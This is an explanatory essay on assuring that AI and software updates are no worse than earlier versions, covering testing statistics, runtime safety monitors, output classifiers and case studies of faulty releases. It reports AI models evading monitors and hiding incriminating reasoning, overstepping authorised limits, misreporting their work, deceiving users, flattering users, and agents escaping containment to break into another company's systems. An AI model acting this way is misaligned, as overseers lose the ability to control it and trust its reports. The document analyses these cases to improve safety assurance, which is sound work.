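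Suppose the old version gives dangerous answers to 100 requests out of a million, and the new version gives them to a different 100. The two are equally dangerous, but on a test made from the old version's 100 failures, the old version scores zero and the new one scores 100%. Such a test shows that the developer has removed old faults, but it is a poor way to find new ones. OpenAI partly deals with this by attacking Astra with new automated methods, including attackers that adapt to its answers. It also cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

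Even accurate test results may not settle whether a version is "no worse", because a model can improve in one respect that matters for safety and decline in another. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra stays within its authorised limits better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But Astra has more control over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

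In a made-up example, the old model misbehaves seriously in 2 of every 10,000 tasks and the monitors miss 5% of these cases, so serious misbehavior goes undetected in 1 of every 100,000 tasks. If the new model misbehaves half as often but the monitors miss 15% of cases, the undetected rate rises to 1.5 in 100,000. OpenAI found the evasion mostly in tests where it had told the model to evade, so nobody can calculate the real effect from these results.

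*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the comparison on other grounds. Both models sometimes reason about how a test will grade them, and the author found only three evaluations in which OpenAI compared how often they do this.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The next version was a clearer case of regression. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* reports that the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, handled complex jobs on its own and was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before finishing a task.

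GPT-6.1 Astra was worse in two other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, and could use outside tools or services even when this might be unsafe. It also did not always tell users the truth about what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests.

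Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised limits or for how it reported its work, according to LBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of latest model amid safety concerns*. At about the same time, OpenAI had paused training of its most powerful models because one of them had reached an outside chatbot during a test. The model that reached the chatbot was a different one, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*.

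Less than four weeks before the cancellation, OpenAI had said that GPT-6 Astra was better than Sol at staying within authorised limits. An assessor who assumed from this that the next version would be at least as good at staying within them would have been wrong.

The improvement and the regression may be connected. A model that keeps working when a task becomes difficult finishes more tasks, but some of the obstacles are limits it should respect. Jain told the Journal that this balance is hard to get right. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause, so the connection is only a plausible guess.

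This case fairly counts in favour of testing, since OpenAI's tests found a serious regression and the company cancelled a major release because of it. The tests caught the behaviour because it was common enough to observe. If GPT-6.1 Astra had exceeded its authority only once in a hundred million tasks, the same tests would almost certainly have missed it. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, pointed out that the information OpenAI had released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, he added that tests of a single agent cannot always predict how a group of agents will behave.

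Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The company had hoped to reuse the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra in later versions. A developer that does this has to show that it has corrected the behaviour throughout the model's use. Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, warned after the cancellation that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may leave the underlying cause in place. He wanted evidence that any improvement "holds beyond those tests". A developer that uses one version's failures to train the next needs fresh tests to show that the next version is no worse.

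## Keeping a fixed safety monitor around a changing model

Showing that each version of a model is no worse than the last takes a great deal of testing, and engineers must repeat it with every update. Some avoid this by basing the safety claim on a safety monitor, a separate component that checks the model's outputs and can block them or force the system into a safe state. Developers can then change the model as often as they like. If the monitor is simple, engineers can verify it thoroughly once and then leave it unchanged.

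### The Simplex architecture

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes Simplex, a design of this kind designed to let operators update control software while it is running. Critical systems often run the same program on three computers and use the majority output, which makes updates awkward. If engineers upgrade one computer, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new program has a bug, the faulty output becomes the majority.

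In Simplex, one computer controls the equipment and the others check only whether the equipment stays within agreed limits. A new program can therefore behave differently from the old one, but it loses control of the equipment if it breaks the limits. In a demonstration, the team balanced an upright pendulum and invited the audience to put bugs into the control program while it ran. They reported that the audience could improve the control but not make it worse.

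Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They run the fast program first, through an interface that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or alter them. A short check then tests whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, however often someone changes the fast program.

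Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. The aircraft has complex software for normal flight control and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle. This design works only if faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or stop it from acting in time.

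### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it saved an F-16 in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

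A monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent the harm. If a car is two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, braking can no longer prevent the crash. Engineers therefore work out the set of states from which the backup controller can always avoid an accident, and the monitor hands control to the backup before the system leaves that set. If the set is correct, the system stays safe whatever the main controller commands, and Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change the main controller. The guarantee fails if the real aircraft differs too much from the mathematical model. Hobbs and colleagues also still want some confidence in the main controller.

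ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions not built to traditional aerospace standards. Its examples include a machine-learning autopilot. DO-178C is difficult to apply to neural networks, so runtime assurance may give their developers another option.

### Acting, checking and fallback in driverless cars

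Some driverless cars divide the work among three channels, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. The acting channel, which usually relies on machine learning, plans the car's path. The checking channel approves or rejects each plan. If it rejects one, the fallback channel can take over and do something simple, such as stopping the car safely.

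*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) points out that engineers can build such safety subsystems without machine learning and verify them by conventional methods. Such verification could justify much of the 90% prior confidence that reduced the required test distance to 69 million miles in the earlier example.

A checker's record is hard to interpret. If the car brakes after the checker rejects a plan, nobody sees whether that plan would have caused a crash, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened. They also need to know whether each error was an unnecessary stop or a missed danger, which a total such as four errors in 50,000 checks doesn't show. Salako and Muhammad show that records without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

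### What an update does to the failure rate

Suppose a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 demands and its monitor misses 1% of those failures. An update then makes the model fail ten times as often.

| | Model fails | Monitor misses | Failures that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| After, if the miss rate holds | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
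| After, if the new failures are harder to catch | 1 in 1,000 | 1% of old kinds, 10% of new kinds | About 1 in 11,000 |

In the last row, the new model with its monitor is almost as dangerous as the old model was without one.

Estimating the model's failure rate and the monitor's miss rate separately does not by itself reduce the number of tests, even though each rate is much larger than their product. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 1% of failures takes 300 failures, all of them caught. A model that fails once in 10,000 demands needs about three million demands to produce 300 failures, which is as many as a direct test of the whole system would take. Developers save work only if they get the failures from somewhere else, such as an older version of the model or faults they have inserted on purpose. They then have to assume that the monitor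 catches the new model's failures equally well.

### How the monitor's success depends on the model

*Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) shows why this assumption is unsafe. A monitor's coverage, the share of failures it catches, depends on which failures the main component produces. Suppose engineers fix a bug whose failures the monitor always caught, but the fix introduces a rarer one whose failures it can't detect. The main component now fails less often, but more failures get past the monitor.

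They accept inserted faults as a fair test in some cases. For example, engineers can expose a computer to stronger radiation than it will meet in service, which should produce the same kinds of memory error more often. But there is no similar reason to expect inserted programming mistakes to resemble real ones. In principle, a change in the main component could move the monitor's coverage to any value from 0 to 100%.

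Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a simulated car. They saved five versions of a neural network as it learned to drive and tested each on 2,400 scenarios, made from 150 trips by varying the amount of traffic and the random events. The monitor, which used no machine learning, measured the distance and speed of obstacles with a laser sensor and braked if a crash was coming.

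The team first let each version drive without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the same trips and allowed the monitor to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. The monitor therefore could not cause crashes in this test, although real emergency braking sometimes does.

The fifth version was the safest driver on its own, and the second version was the next safest. With the monitor, the order reversed. These are the results with twice the normal number of vehicles on the road:

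| | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Version 5 caused 26% fewer crashes than version 2 without the monitor, but 18% more with it. Version 5 had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor handled well, so a larger share of its remaining crashes were hard for the monitor to prevent. With the monitor, version 5 was also worse than version 2 at the other three traffic levels, though only slightly in normal traffic. Averaged over all four levels, assuming that the monitor still worked as well as it had with version 2 would have led to underestimating version 5's crash rate with the monitor by 39%.

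The simulated car crashed far more often than any real car, and the five versions came from one course of training. Terrosi and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't show whether such reversals are common. Every version was also safer with the monitor than without it. But developers can't assume that the reversal won't happen, so the researchers want them to reassess the model and monitor together after every change to the model. Reassessment gets harder as the model improves. If the model fails once in a million demands, collecting 300 failures takes about 300 million demands, and someone has to recognise the failures without relying on the monitor.

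### When the estimate survives an update

An assessor can avoid this problem if the monitor catches every dangerous failure, because its coverage is then 100% whatever the model does. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2010) consider a system with one ordinary channel and another so simple that engineers can plausibly claim it is perfect.

Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the monitor is perfect, and the model fails once in 10,000 demands. If the remaining 1% doubt is independent of how often the model fails, the chance of a failure getting past the monitor on a given demand is at most 1% of 1 in 10,000, or 1 in a million. If an update makes the model fail ten times as often, the limit rises to 1 in 100,000. This holds even if all the new failures are of unfamiliar kinds, because the 1% is the chance that the monitor has any fault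 at all, and changing the model doesn't affect that.

This explains why Hobbs and colleagues can say verification need not be repeated, while Terrosi and colleagues want it repeated every time. The check in Sha's sorting example covers every possible wrong answer, but the simulated car's monitor had to recognise hazards from imperfect measurements and stop in time, so it would inevitably miss some. Whether a developer can keep a monitor fixed therefore depends mainly on whether anyone can fully specify what the model must never do, in a form that a simple program can check.

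### Safe states for language models

A safe fallback is difficult to provide for language models. A chatbot can usually refuse to answer, although a refusal can also do harm, for example in a medical emergency. An agent that is halfway through moving a company's records from one system to another may have no safe way to stop, like a car too close to a wall to brake in time, so the monitor has to check the plan before the agent starts. A developer could hand the task to an older model, much as the Boeing 777 can use the 747's control laws, but an older language model is neither simple nor verified.

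The approach works best where a conventional program can check the work or do it instead. *GURU* (2026) proposes a system in which learned agents suggest solutions to engineering problems and fixed rules determine when to use a validated conventional program. But no short program can determine whether a page of chemistry would help someone build a weapon. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate for AI agents' changes to cloud computing systems. The gate can ensure that no change takes effect without approval, but the judgement that a change is sensible is still probabilistic.

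### Output classifiers

Developers therefore often use a second learned model as the monitor. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes classifiers trained to screen questions and answers for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. In an automated test with 10,000 attack prompts, 86% succeeded against the unguarded model and 4.4% against the guarded one, so the classifiers missed roughly 5% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. They also blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

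*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) recommends reporting the harm a monitor prevents, the harm that remains, and the useful work it blocks. The third measure is needed because a monitor that blocked everything would score perfectly on the first two. But all three figures describe one model and one set of attacks. A more capable model might give dangerous help in forms that the classifiers' training examples did not include.

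*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes a version that needs less computation. Testers attacked it for about 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness, and it blocked only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Part of the monitor reads the guarded model's internal activity, which probably makes the monitor harder to keep fixed. New weights can change what that activity represents, so the developer would have to check this part again and perhaps retrain it.

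Learned monitors also tend to change, because developers update them to stop new attacks or, as with Claude Fable 5.2, to block fewer harmless requests. The monitor and the model may also fail on the same inputs, as two filters trained on similar data can.

### Permission limits

Permission limits come closer to Sha's design because ordinary software can enforce them. If an agent has no means of sending email, replacing its model does not give it one. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a conventional program placed between a language model and its tools. The program tracks where each piece of data came from and applies fixed rules before each action, so that instructions hidden in a web page or email cannot make the agent send private data to a stranger. The guarded system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unguarded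 one.

The guarantee covers only what the rules forbid. An agent with permission to edit a customer database can still fill it with mistakes. The software that enforces the limits also has to be sound. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of containment by exploiting security flaws, which violated Sha's requirement that the complex part be unable to corrupt the simple one.

Many products ask the user to approve risky actions, which makes a person the monitor. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of such requests, so approval can easily become a habit. The company offered a learned classifier to make some of these decisions. It blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Even if it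 is 17%, about a sixth of such actions would still get through, and the next model may overstep in ways the classifier catches less often.

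## What past faulty updates show

So far, the case for tests, staged rollouts and monitors has rested mostly on calculations and experiments. Companies have also published detailed accounts of faulty updates, which show how these protections work in practice. All the updates described here had a fault that got past development, so they differ mainly in how quickly people found the fault and how far the harm spread, the other two factors of release risk.

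### CrowdStrike's content update

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that watches computers for signs of attack. New versions of the program go first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to other customers, who can choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also sends Falcon "rapid response content", which describes suspicious behaviour to look for, but in 2024 it did not release these updates in stages. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes this content as configuration data, not code.

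At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released two new pieces of content, one of which made Windows computers crash. The underlying mistake dated from February, when CrowdStrike introduced a type of content with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. All earlier content of this type accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The faulty content required a specific value there, so the program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

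CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the mistake got past several checks. The 12 fixed cases in the automated tests all accepted anything in the 21st field, as did a stress test in March. Another program checked each new piece of content before release, but on the assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 values.

CrowdStrike also relied on its record of releasing four pieces of this type of content in March and April without trouble. Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give the next release a 5 in 6 chance of success after four successes. Even that estimate was too high, because none of the four had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence about this fault.

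CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices and disrupted airlines, banks, media and healthcare, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024). The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received it. But Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so many of the others crashed again on every restart until someone repaired them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that about 99% of the usual number of Windows computers were online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

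If CrowdStrike had sent the content to 1% of these devices first, it would have crashed at most about 85,000 of them, even if engineers had still taken 78 minutes to react. CrowdStrike now releases such content in stages, with a waiting period at each one. It also changed Falcon so that it can't read past the end of the list, which limits the harm from this kind of mistake even if every test misses it.

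### Cloudflare's configuration changes

Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. One of its services classifies visitors as people or bots with a machine learning model, which uses the traits listed in a file. To respond quickly to new bots, Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes and, in 2025, sent each new version to its whole network at once.

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces the file. The database then returned duplicate entries, and the file's list of traits grew from about 60 to more than the 200 that Cloudflare's software could accept. The software could have rejected the file but crashed instead, and visitors to many websites saw error pages.

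The engineers were applying the permission change to one part of the database at a time, but they had not staged the release of the file that the database produced. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had built it, so the network kept failing and recovering (Cloudflare, 2025). This looked like an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down too.

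The first errors appeared at 11:28 UTC, and an automated test detected the problem three minutes later, but engineers did not stop the bad files until 14:24. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Cloudflare called it the company's worst outage since 2019. An older version of its software, still in use for some customers, kept running but scored every visitor as a bot, so some websites blocked real people. If all of Cloudflare's software had failed this way, the company might have taken longer to notice the fault.

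A second outage followed on 5 December, while Cloudflare was protecting customers from a newly discovered security flaw. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers released the main change in stages, but then used a system that reaches the whole network within seconds to turn off an internal testing tool that could not handle the change. Turning off the tool triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. Websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for 25 minutes.

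The engineers had turned off the tool with a kill switch, which quickly disables a misbehaving rule. They had used the switch safely before, but never on a rule of this type. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) defends kill switches but points out that every reliability feature adds complexity, which can create new kinds of failure. Perrow made the same argument about safety devices.

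Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) traces both outages to configuration changes that reached most of the network within seconds. New software, by contrast, went first to employees and then to a growing share of customers. The company concluded that it rarely needed such speed and began staging configuration changes too.

That work caused another outage on 20 February 2026, when Cloudflare deployed a program to automate the removal of customers' internet addresses, which staff had done by hand. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the program was supposed to request a list of addresses awaiting deletion. A mistake in the request made the server return all the addresses that customers had brought to Cloudflare, and the program began to delete them.

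It worked through the list gradually, so engineers could stop it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks of addresses. But the program had also deleted some customers' settings, and engineers needed more than four hours to restore everything. (Tuber and Trumic give a total of six hours and seven minutes, but the outage in their own timeline lasts just over five hours.)

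In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it now releases most configuration changes in steps, with automatic rollback. Its software also keeps using the last good file if it receives one it can't read. The company says the change that caused the November outage would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. That is plausible, because the fault was obvious and appeared quickly, but it is Cloudflare's own prediction.

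### Tesla's version 10.3

Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla released version 10.3 of its "Full Self-Driving" beta software to a limited group of owners. The update interrupted communication between two computer chips when a car woke from certain standby modes. The car could then misjudge the speed of nearby vehicles and brake suddenly for no reason. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which it filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, doesn't describe what tests the company had run before the release.

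Owners began to report false warnings and braking the next morning. Within hours, Tesla stopped installing the update. On cars that already had it, the company either restored an earlier version or turned off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. By evening its engineers had reproduced the fault and written a fix, which they tested overnight and released on Monday morning. According to the first version of Tesla's recall report, all but 17 cars had the fix by 29 October.

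The amended report lists 11,728 cars and 39 customer reports, or about one report per 300 cars, with no known crashes or injuries. If Tesla had released the update to a million cars, the same rate would have produced about 3,300 reports. If it had released the update to only 117 cars, 1% of the actual group, the chance of at least one report would have been about one in three, so the fault might have gone unnoticed.

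Limiting the release reduced the possible harm but didn't make the fault harmless. If each report was a separate incident, we can conclude from 39 incidents without a crash only that, with 95% confidence, the chance of such an incident causing one is below about 7%. Turning off emergency braking also removed a protection until the fix arrived, much as returning to older software did on the A320.

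Tesla took far longer to withdraw another feature that it had released to the same limited programme. In October 2020 it introduced "rolling stops", which let cars pass some stop signs slowly without stopping. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* records that the company decided to disable the feature only in January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA. A staged rollout can't stop a dangerous feature that the developer regards as correct, and here the cars were behaving as designed, so Tesla had no malfunction to notice.

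### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. The new version flattered users. It could also fuel their anger, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

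OpenAI thinks several changes may have combined to make the model flatter users, although each had looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

The update passed the automated tests OpenAI used to decide on releases, but none of them measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly wrong. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of users who had the old one. Users seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it despite the expert testers' doubts.

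More test users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, because the fault could attract good ratings. OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and to judge the result, so the same weakness affected both protections. This is a common-cause failure, as when a flood disables several safety systems at a nuclear plant.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, but neither of OpenAI's accounts estimates how many were harmed. Restoring the old model could not reverse any decisions people had made with the faulty version's encouragement.

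OpenAI promised to test for flattery before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good. This gives human testers more authority, but they are unlikely to encounter a fault that appears once in a million conversations.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

In August and September 2025, some of Claude's answers got worse because of three faults in the software and hardware settings that Anthropic used to run its models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company ordinarily runs benchmarks and safety tests and releases changes to a small canary group first.

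The first fault, on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for very long conversations. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic misrouted many more. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. A canary for the original change could not have measured this rate, because a different update caused the increase.

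The effect on users was also uneven, because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message misrouted.

The second fault, on 25 August, sometimes made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious errors in code. The third began on 26 August, when Anthropic replaced a workaround with what it believed was a proper fix. Anthropic had used the workaround since December 2024 because its software occasionally dropped the most likely next word. The workaround had also been hiding another bug, in a shortcut for finding the most likely words, and removing it allowed that bug to affect answers.

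Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Misrouting can also have little effect on the average test score. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly when requests are routed properly and 70% when they are misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average score falls by 0.08 percentage points. Even at 16%, it falls by only 1.6 points, and chance alone can easily move the score on a 1,000-question test by a point or two.

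Users began to complain in early August, but their reports varied so much that Anthropic did not open an investigation until later that month. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could examine. The company reversed the second fault on 2 September and the third on 4 and 12 September, depending on the model. It began fixing the routing fault on 4 September and finished on all platforms on 18 September, 44 days after that fault appeared.

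Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the live service, but in spring 2026 the three other changes described earlier made Claude Code worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that each change affected a different portion of traffic on its own schedule, which again produced conflicting complaints. LeadDev adds that the faulty line in the system prompt limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and that Anthropic removed it after four days. These faults had different causes, so the earlier reforms may still have helped, but they didn't solve the problem of diagnosing several overlapping changes.

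### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their containment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The evaluation itself caused the harm, before any public release, so a canary release to a small group of users could not have limited it.

Containment was the factor that failed. OpenAI could stop the agents, but neither stopping them nor cancelling a release, as it later did with GPT-6.1 Astra, could have undone the break-in.

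The earlier formula for risk per release counted the harm a version might do in service. To bound the total risk, a developer must also count the harm it might do during training and testing. This risk may grow as models become more capable. Realistic tests, which give an agent real tools and network access, are harder for it to recognise as tests but also give it more ways to cause harm. Developers therefore need strong containment before they know how dangerous the model is.

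### The cases compared

| Case | Released in stages? | Did the measures in use reveal the fault? | Time from change to reversal or fix | Did reversal undo the harm? | Main weakness after the fault got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | No | Yes, quickly | 78 minutes | No, many computers needed repair | Detection too late, poor containment |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Database change yes, resulting file no | Yes, but the cause took hours to find | About 3½ hours | Service returned, but the outage had already done damage | Slow diagnosis, poor containment |
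| Tesla, October 2021 | Yes, about 11,700 cars | Yes, through owners' reports | Less than two days | Yes, as far as Tesla knew | None obvious |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Yes, after a small user test | No, test users liked it | About five days | Not for decisions users had already made | Detection |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Yes, in its usual process | Not for weeks | 8 to 44 days | Not for bad answers users had already relied on | Detection |
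| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No public release | Not applicable | No release to reverse | No | Containment |

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare already had staged rollouts that might have limited the damage, but did not use them for the changes that caused it. They wanted to act faster than attackers and treated configuration as less dangerous than code. CrowdStrike's faulty content was meant to collect information about possible new attack methods, so delaying it by an hour would probably have done little harm. Both companies decided how carefully to release a change based on its type, when they should have considered how much it could break. Boeing made a related mistake when it expanded MCAS without reconsidering how severe a failure could be.

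AI developers face the same temptation, because a system prompt, a filter or a permission can look like just a setting. After Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed traffic, the share of misdirected requests rose to 20 times its original level in the worst hour.

A staged release helped most when the fault was obvious and annoyed people. Tesla owners complained about sudden braking the morning after the update, but GPT-4o's users rated the faulty version well. Anthropic's users noticed that something was wrong before the company's tests detected it. The faults that took longest to find were all in AI models' answers, where an error can look like normal variation. This suggests that severe AI failures could also be hard to catch early, unless milder and more obvious ones come first.

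Rollback worked best when the faulty version had changed nothing outside itself. Cloudflare's traffic recovered soon after the company restored an old file in November, but in February, stopping the faulty program did not restore the settings it had deleted. An AI agent with permission to delete records is more like the February program, so its developer would need backups of the data as well as a copy of the old model.

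Several of these failures fit Perrow's account of small mistakes that combine. CrowdStrike's crash required a missing value, a flawed check and new content that used the 21st field. OpenAI released a set of changes that had each looked good alone, and one of Anthropic's fixes exposed a fault that an earlier fix had hidden.

But ordinary precautions would have stopped or limited some of these failures. Falcon could have checked the length of its list, and Cloudflare's software could have kept the old file when the new one was too long. Neither precaution required predicting the exact accident. OpenAI could also have tested for flattery, which its researchers had already discussed as a risk in GPT-4o. These cases therefore support Perrow's claim that people miss interactions, but not the stronger claim that the accidents were unavoidable.

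### What the record leaves out

These cases don't show how likely an update is to cause serious harm, because they were selected for having gone wrong. One part of Cloudflare's network began more than 50 deployments in a single week in 2026, and most updates like these are never reported on. Calculating a failure rate would require counting the harmless updates too and separating minor changes from those that could have done real damage.

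Even a complete count of past updates may be too small to pin down the failure rate. OpenAI reports that it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the withdrawn update was one of them, one in five failed, and the underlying failure rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 72%.

The companies also wrote most of these accounts themselves. They have the best access to the evidence but also an interest in presenting the fault as understood and corrected. Their claims that new procedures would have prevented an outage are predictions, and Cloudflare's February outage shows that the reforms can introduce new faults. Near misses that a company fixed quietly may never become public.

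Few of these cases were catastrophic. CrowdStrike's update comes closest to the definition used here, because it disrupted essential services worldwide and withdrawing it did not repair the damage. The companies reported no deaths in their accounts of the five faulty updates, but a software company might not know about harm to a patient whose hospital had lost its computers.

The faults in these five updates also appeared fairly often. Falcon crashed almost as soon as it used the new content, about one Tesla in 300 produced a report within two days, and Anthropic's routing error initially affected 8 requests in 1,000. A fault that causes one disaster in ten million requests would be much harder to find. The companies' experience with common faults therefore cannot show how often they have released a rare one that has not yet been triggered.

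## How often to update, and what rules govern a change

A developer who updates less often has fewer chances to introduce a rare fault, but users have to live longer with the faults already in the model.

### The cost of waiting

Sometimes a fix exists but has not been released. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's source code had contained a correction since February, before anyone knew the mistake created a security hole, but no new version came out at the time, so people using the released version stayed exposed for months.

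A system can also get worse without being changed, because the conditions it was built for change. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2021 that the University of Michigan's hospital had switched off a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in April 2020. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and the program was raising false alarms. Without updates, a language model gradually falls behind current events, and attackers have time to find wording that gets past a filter.

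### A model of the update interval

A simple model balances the two kinds of harm. Let *c* be the expected harm from each release, in any convenient unit, such as hours of lost service. Assume that each release fixes all the known problems, and that the rate of harm from new, unfixed ones then grows by *g* per day. If the developer releases every *T* days, that rate climbs from zero to *gT* and averages *gT*/2. The harm from the release itself, spread over the interval, is *c*/*T* per day. The average daily harm is therefore

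*c*/*T* + *gT*/2.

Its slope is −*c*/*T*² + *g*/2, which is zero when *T* = √(2*c*/*g*). With *c* = 2 and *g* = 0.01, the best interval is √400, or 20 days.

| Days between releases | Daily harm from releases | Daily harm from waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.425 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.025 | 0.4 | 0.425 |

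Doubling or halving the best interval raises the total by only 25%, so rough estimates of *c* and *g* are good enough. The formula also implies that a developer who makes each release safer should release more often. Halving *c* shortens the best interval from 20 days to 14.

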